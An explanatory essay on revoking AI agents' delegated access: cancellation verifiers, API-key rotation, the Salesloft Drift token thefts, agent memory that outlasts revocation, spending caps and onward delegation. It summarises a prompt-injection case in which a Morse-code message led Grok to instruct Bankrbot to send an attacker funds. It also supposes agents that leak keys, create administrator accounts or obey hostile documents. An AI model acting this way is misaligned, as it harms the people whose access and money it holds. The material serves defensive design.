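Zhu and Wang prove that a yes from the verifier is always correct under their assumptions. The hardest assumption to satisfy in practice is probably that the list from the first step is complete. If Worker reached a service that nobody listed, the verifier could return yes while a job was waiting there. The proof also assumes that every protected effect passes through a sink with a working barrier, and that the sinks report honestly.

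They wrote a small implementation and tested it on 17 cases. The most informative compare three ways of stopping the same job. In each, a separate process reported that it had scheduled an effect, the test program sent a cancellation, and the process acknowledged it and then attempted the effect anyway:

| What the controller did | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
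| Cancelled the task and retired the epoch | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, retired the epoch and installed a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |

The job and the order of events were otherwise the same, so the barrier must have caused the refusals. Other cases involved a system restart, an undelivered message or a missing barrier. All 17 cases produced the outcome that Zhu and Wang had specified in advance, and a separately written checker gave the same result for each.

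They then altered records of these runs in 44 ways, for example so that a message was sent after the epoch had been retired. They also recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally reveal tampering, so the checker could detect the changes only from events that made no sense. It rejected all 44 altered versions.

A test suite like this can show that a program follows its design in the cases its creators thought of, and a counterexample can expose a mistake in the design. These tests don't show how the protocol would work with services that Zhu and Wang didn't build, because every test ran on local files, the effects were only log entries, and no outside provider took part. Names such as MCP and A2A in the test cases refer to kinds of service, not working connections. The protocol needs barriers and receipts that the cancellation commands described earlier don't supply, and it's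 still unclear whether providers will offer them.

### Services that Parent can't see into

Some agents will always be partly hidden. An early version of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a standard for connecting "potentially opaque" agents, which can work together without access to one another's internal state. Suppose Worker passed part of its task to such an agent at another company, along with access to a service there, and the company offers no way to list unfinished work, no barrier and no enforced expiry.

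Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can safely answer yes in this case. The other company's agent may have finished everything, or it may still have a timer that will use the old access next Tuesday. Parent receives exactly the same messages in both situations until the timer goes off, so any method of deciding must treat them alike. A method that answers yes is wrong if there is a timer, and one that never answers yes fails to identify the safe situation. A random choice doesn't help, because the chance of a yes would also be the same in both.

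More evidence of the same kind doesn't help either. Even after a second acknowledgement of the cancellation, or a month without activity, a timer could still be set for the following month. Parent needs either evidence that would differ depending on whether a timer is set, such as a complete list of unfinished work, or a way to make the timer harmless, such as a barrier at the service or an expiry time that the service enforces on the job as well as on the token.

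Parent can't add these features to another company's service after the fact. A gateway in front of the service would block new requests but wouldn't stop a timer already running inside it. Parent can avoid the problem when it assigns the work by keeping the commit point on its own side. If the outside agent can only propose code changes, and Parent's own deployment service controls whether they are published, a timer at the other company can at most send another proposal.

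## What a revocation cannot take back

Parent can keep the commit point on its own side only if it arranges this before handing anything over. Suppose instead that a person gives Parent an API key for the deployment service, and Parent copies the key into Worker's prompt. Parent isn't an administrator of the service, so it can't cancel the key. An hour later it wants Worker to stop deploying, but four things are true:

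1. Worker holds a reference that is enough by itself to deploy.
2. Nothing under Parent's control lies between Worker's use of the key and the deployment.
3. Parent can't change the deployment service or the list of keys it accepts.
4. Parent can't stop Worker.

Worker can deploy for as long as the service accepts the key. Parent can mark the grant as revoked in its own records or tell Worker to stop, but neither makes the service reject the key.

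A service may keep accepting a key for years. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that in June 2026 intruders entered the systems of Klue, a market intelligence company, with a long-dormant API credential left over from an abandoned prototype.

### Three remedies and their costs

Parent can escape the conclusion only by making one of the four statements false.

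Parent could make sure it is able to stop Worker, for instance by running Worker in a process that Parent can end. Parent would then lose any unfinished work, and stopping Worker prevents further use of the key only if Worker has the sole copy. A key is text, so Worker may already have left it in a log or sent it to Helper.

Confinement prevents this by cutting off Worker's channels to the outside before it receives the key. Blocking only some of them may not be enough. Miller and colleagues discuss Boebert's 1984 argument about a system with secret and public levels. A secret-level program is allowed to read public memory but not write to it. A public-level program stores its capability for writing to public memory in that memory. The secret-level program reads the capability and can then use it to copy secrets into public memory.

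Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if capabilities can travel wherever data can, which most capability systems prevent. But API keys do travel as data, so if Worker can write to a notes file that Helper can read but not write, Worker can pass Helper the key. This makes strict confinement awkward for an agent, because Worker needs a channel to report its results, and that channel could also carry the key. Parent can narrow the channel, for example by accepting only a yes or no, but Worker then becomes less useful.

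The second remedy is a caretaker, membrane or gateway, installed before the grant. It adds a component that must be running for every call. If Worker already has the key, a gateway helps only once the service stops accepting that key from anyone but the gateway.

Finally, an administrator can rotate the key, which means issuing a new one and cancelling the old one. Rotation works no matter how many copies Worker has made or where it has sent them. But if Reviewer and a nightly backup program use the same key, they also stop working until they receive the new one. The administrator could avoid the interruption by letting both keys work for a day, but Worker could then keep deploying for that day. If each recipient has a separate key, the administrator can cancel Worker's immediately without interrupting the others.

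On some services, an administrator can cancel a key only by replacing the resource it opens, for instance by moving the code to a new repository and shutting down the old one. Every program that used the old address then needs the new one.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, companies had to apply these remedies on a large scale after an intruder stole OAuth tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for business websites. Drift used the tokens to record sales leads in its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' records about their own customers. Each business was in Parent's position, and Drift was in Worker's. No agent had gone wrong, but an agent that leaked its bearer tokens would leave its parent with the same problem.

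Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give Google's account of the thefts. Together with statements from Salesloft's *Trust Center*, from the network company Cloudflare (2025) and from the software company Workday, it establishes this order of events:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 8 to 18 | The intruder copies data from many companies' Salesforce accounts |
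| August 17 | The intruder exports the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| August 23 | Cloudflare and Workday learn of the problem |
| August 26 to 29 | Cloudflare rotates 104 of its own API tokens, which it found in the copied cases |
| August 28 | Google reports that the intruder also had tokens for Drift's email integration, and that Google has revoked them |
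| September 5 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

The revocation on August 20 closed the route into Salesforce, but Cloudflare had seen no activity by the intruder since August 17. The delay is understandable. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (2026) explains that requests with a stolen token look like ordinary use because they come from an integration that the company has approved. It puts the number of organizations potentially exposed at more than 700.

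The intruder had copied support cases, account records, user records and sales opportunities. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to find credentials in them, including access keys for Amazon Web Services, passwords, and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Revoking Drift's tokens did not cancel these credentials, because other systems had issued them. Somebody had to find each one and cancel it there.

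Cloudflare's handling of its 104 tokens is an example of that going well. Customers had pasted the tokens into support requests. Cloudflare wrote programs to search the copied text for strings that looked like its credentials, and rotated each token as soon as it was found. It saw no sign that anyone had misused the tokens, but they had stayed valid for nine to twelve days after the export. The same cases also contained credentials for other services, which Cloudflare couldn't cancel. It could only urge its customers to cancel them, and it notified them on September 2, sixteen days after the export.

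In an earlier incident, on August 9, the intruder tested a Cloudflare customer's API token. The intruder had an exact copy, but the token had been cancelled, so Cloudflare's system rejected it as invalid.

Drift's own credentials also needed more than one revocation. Salesloft initially said the problem didn't affect customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. Google then found the stolen email tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft rotated the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys, which Salesloft couldn't cancel. Those customers had to revoke the keys themselves at each service.

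The first public notice asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens. A customer who followed it would have replaced one token and had no reason to look for others in the copied data.

IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) reports that the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a data breach and extortion demands in January 2026, which the news site BleepingComputer traced to data from the Drift thefts. Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni told IT Brew that other stolen secrets "remain valid until each customer rotates them".

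The clean-up also disrupted work for people who had done nothing wrong. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account, then reconnected them with new secrets and tighter controls. Salesforce disabled its integrations with both Drift and Salesloft's main product, although Salesloft reported no evidence of malicious activity in the main product's integration. Salesloft's customers could no longer import records from Salesforce or log their sales activity in it, and staff had to reconcile the two sets of data before restoring the connection. Drift was offline for eleven days.

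### What outlasts a perfect membrane

Suppose Parent had used a membrane with no leaks and revoked access the moment something went wrong. Some results of Worker's access would remain:

| What remains | Example | What Parent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Data that Worker read | A list of customers' email addresses | Ask for deletion, and cancel any credentials in the data |
| Notes in an agent's memory | A summary of an unfixed security flaw | Delete the notes, if Parent controls where the agent keeps them |
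| Accounts and keys that Worker created | A new administrator account on the deployment service | Find them and remove them |
| Permissions that Worker changed | A private repository that is now public | Change them back, though strangers may have copied the code |
| Messages that Worker sent | An email promising a customer a refund | Send a correction |

Of the things a revocation cannot take back, memory is the most specific to language-model agents. Some harnesses let an agent save notes and load them in later sessions. While Worker has access to the repository, it might save a note that the login page accepts expired passwords. Parent then revokes the access, and a week later a new session of Worker starts with that note in its input. The membrane hasn't failed, because the note is plain text that Worker wrote itself.

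Deleting such notes is harder than deleting a copied file. A search for passages from the repository won't find a summary in different words, and Worker may have combined what it read there with information from elsewhere. Parent can make deletion easier by giving Worker a separate memory store for each grant and erasing the whole store when the grant ends. This also erases harmless lessons, such as how to run the tests. Parent must also end the current session, since the model's input still contains everything Worker read during that session.

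Accounts and keys are more dangerous than notes because they let Worker act again after the revocation. If Worker creates an administrator account on the deployment service, the new account's password crosses the membrane as plain text, like any other password.

Salesloft's intruder created access in a similar way. Between March and June 2025, before the thefts from Salesforce, the intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically. Salesloft dates the whole intrusion from March 22 to September 5, so it continued for more than two weeks after the Salesforce tokens were revoked. Salesloft doesn't say whether the guest user or the workflows contributed to the later activity. During the clean-up, it blocked access to its GitHub account by outside collaborators and through personal access tokens.

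Parent can prevent much of this by leaving certain methods out of the grant. An agent that fixes tests rarely needs to create users, issue keys or change who can see a repository. If Worker does need one of these powers, Parent should have the service record everything Worker creates, so that Parent knows what to clean up. As with leftover callbacks, Parent should do the cleanup after revoking Worker's access.

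### Acting for an outsider

Worker can also act as a proxy for an outsider, as Alice did when she read a file for Bob. Suppose a stranger writes in a public bug report that Worker should deploy a particular version of the code, and Worker does so. The stranger has no key or account, and the deployment service's log shows an ordinary deployment by Worker.

*Delegation Without Escalation* (Hasbini, 2026) describes an attack on xAI's agent Grok, which had a cryptocurrency wallet. In Hasbini's account, the attacker sent the wallet a membership token that gave Grok permission to make transfers through another agent, Bankrbot. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. The translation was an instruction to Bankrbot to send the attacker three billion units of a cryptocurrency. Bankrbot carried it out, at a loss of about $200,000. The attacker never had a credential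 for Grok's wallet, so there was none to revoke.

If Parent revokes Worker's access, Worker can't relay anything more for the stranger. That makes relaying less harmful than leaking a key, which the stranger could go on using without Worker. But revocation doesn't reverse a deployment or a transfer that has already gone through.

Caretakers and membranes don't prevent relaying, because each call comes from an agent that is entitled to make it. Confinement can prevent it if it restricts communication in the right direction. Blocking Worker's outgoing messages keeps the stranger from stealing data through Worker, but not from triggering a deployment, since that only requires Worker to read something. To prevent that, Parent would have to keep Worker away from text that strangers can write, or require approval from outside Worker before each deployment.

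### Whether to forbid onward delegation

A grantor worried about losing track of who has access may want to forbid recipients to pass it on. SPKI, a system of signed permissions, includes a setting for this, and other systems limit how many times recipients can delegate. Alan Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that such bans often make systems less secure.

His main example is a person who is allowed to query and update a database but can't delegate that access any further. They want to run a program that they only half trust and that only needs to query the database. They can't give it a query-only token, because that would be a further delegation, so they may give it their own credential instead. The program can then change the database, and no one can tell from the log which actions were the program's and which were the person's.

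The same could happen between agents. If Parent forbids Worker to delegate, and Worker needs Helper to finish the job, Worker may paste its own token into Helper's prompt. Helper then gets access to the deployment service as well as the repository, and Parent can no longer revoke one agent's access without revoking the other's.

Karp also objects that a grantor can't know how the recipient organizes its work. A limit of three delegations may suit a company's process until the company adds a security check that needs a fourth. Even if a ban on sharing credentials is effective, a recipient can always relay requests on someone else's behalf.

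Hasbini bases this on what he has seen as a consultant, not on a comparison of systems with and without bans. He cites an industry report in which 45.6 percent of teams used shared credentials between agents. That suggests credential sharing is common, but not that bans cause it. Teams may share credentials because it takes less effort.

Hasbini notes that access may spread to branches the original grantor doesn't know exist, so a revocation may never reach them. A chain of three or four agents can form in under a second, too fast for a person to notice. To limit this spread, he recommends that each agent pass on strictly less access than it received, and that chains have a maximum depth, with an explicit policy for what happens when a chain reaches it.

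Bucci, Caballero and Karp's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* adds the danger of combined grants. One grantor might let an agent read customer records, and another might let it send email. Neither intends the agent to email the records to strangers, but the two grants together make that possible. Limiting who may receive each grant would make it less likely that one agent gets both.

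A bad delegation may also harm other people. *Delegation Rights* uses an economic model to compare letting platforms block agents with letting users authorize them freely. An agent's provider doesn't pay for all the harm the agent does to others, so it will spend too little on safety if users can authorize agents freely, which supports limits. But in the model, allowing delegation is also better when people have effective ways around a ban, which is close to Karp's point. The model concerns users who authorize agents, so it offers only an analogy for agents that authorize one another.

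The two sides disagree less than the title of Karp's article suggests. Bucci and colleagues, who include Karp, treat unrestricted redelegation as a failure, but say that blocking it entirely also fails because it leads to credential sharing. They want systems to enforce the narrowing of access at each delegation. Karp accepts that a grantor may have a policy on delegation. He would attach it as a request, ask anyone who departs from it to explain why, and use the logged exceptions to improve the policy.

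It is still disputed whether a system should ever refuse delegation outright. Karp's alternative relies on people wanting to follow a policy unless it stops them doing their jobs. An agent influenced by a hostile document may not want to, and a language model can easily write a plausible reason for an exception. A ban wouldn't fully control that agent either, because it could relay requests. For most access, Parent therefore does better to make narrow delegation easy and log it. A ban is easier to justify for access such as deployment, as long as Worker never sees the credential and so can't share it.

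### Limits set before the grant

Parent can limit the damage before it knows that anything is wrong, for example by restricting the network addresses from which a token is accepted. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses, while the intruder in the Salesforce thefts used others. If a company had told Salesforce to accept Drift's tokens only from the known addresses, Salesforce would have refused the intruder's requests on the first day. The intruder might still have been able to send them from Drift's own cloud systems, which it had also accessed.

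A limit on volume would have helped too. Before the export, the intruder at Cloudflare looked up the limits on Salesforce requests, which Cloudflare believes helped the intruder avoid detection. A chatbot that records sales leads needs to read far fewer cases than a whole company does. If the chatbot's own limit had been 100 cases an hour, the intruder could have copied about 11,000 cases in the about 109 hours between first logging in and the end of the export. An hourly limit only slows the loss, which keeps growing until somebody revokes the token.

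A cap on the total does fix a maximum. Suppose Worker needs test servers, which the deployment service rents out at $8 each for four hours and then shuts down. Parent asks the service to let Worker spend no more than $200. A hostile document then persuades Worker to rent a new server every 12 seconds, which costs $40 a minute:

| Time until revocation takes effect | Loss without a cap | Loss with a $200 cap |
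|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $40 | $40 |
| 5 minutes | $200 | $200 |
| 1 hour | $2,400 | $200 |
| 2 days | $115,200 | $200 |
| Never | No limit | $200 |

After the twenty-fifth server, the service refuses every request. Parent doesn't have to notice the problem or reach the service for this to happen.

The cap is only as good as the way the service counts. Suppose Worker has spent $192 and asks for a server at the same moment as Helper, which shares its access. If the service checks both requests before recording either, each appears to fit, and the total reaches $208. The service has to check and record in a single step:

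```text
if committed + price > 200: refuse
otherwise: committed = committed + price, then rent the server
```

The price must also be the most the purchase can ever cost. A server that runs until somebody turns it off could cost $8 in the first four hours and hundreds of dollars by the end of the month, so the example needs the automatic shutdown.

Parent should also check what the cap covers. A cap of $200 a day allows another $200 for every day that revocation is late. If Worker can start ten subagents and each gets its own $200, they and Worker can spend $2,200 in total. Worker and its subagents should share a single $200 cap that none of them can raise. The cap still limits only what Parent pays, so Worker could publish the customer list using a single $8 server.

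For actions that do harm the first time, Parent can issue single-use grants. Like Santos-Grueiro's reservations, each covers one exact effect, such as deploying one named version of the code. Once the grant is used, any copy that Worker kept or leaked is worthless. If a stranger uses a copy first, they can only trigger the deployment that Parent already approved. The drawbacks are that Parent must issue a new grant each time and the service must handle lost replies. If Worker repeats a request because it never received an answer, the service should return the original result rather than an unexplained refusal.

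No limit on spending or use can recover data that Worker has already read, so the best protection is to send Worker less data. Suppose Worker needs to know how many customers a login fault affected. Instead of giving Worker the login records, Parent could have the service that stores them count the affected customers and return only the total. Worker would still have that total after revocation, but it would never have received the customers' names. For more complicated questions, Worker could send a program to run beside the data, in a sandbox with no network connection.

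Enough answers can still reveal the data itself. If the records included a password of eight lowercase letters, there would be 26⁸ possibilities, or about 209 billion. Each yes-or-no question can rule out half of those that remain, so 38 questions would be enough to find the password. Parent can limit the number of questions, but removing the password before Worker's program runs is safer.
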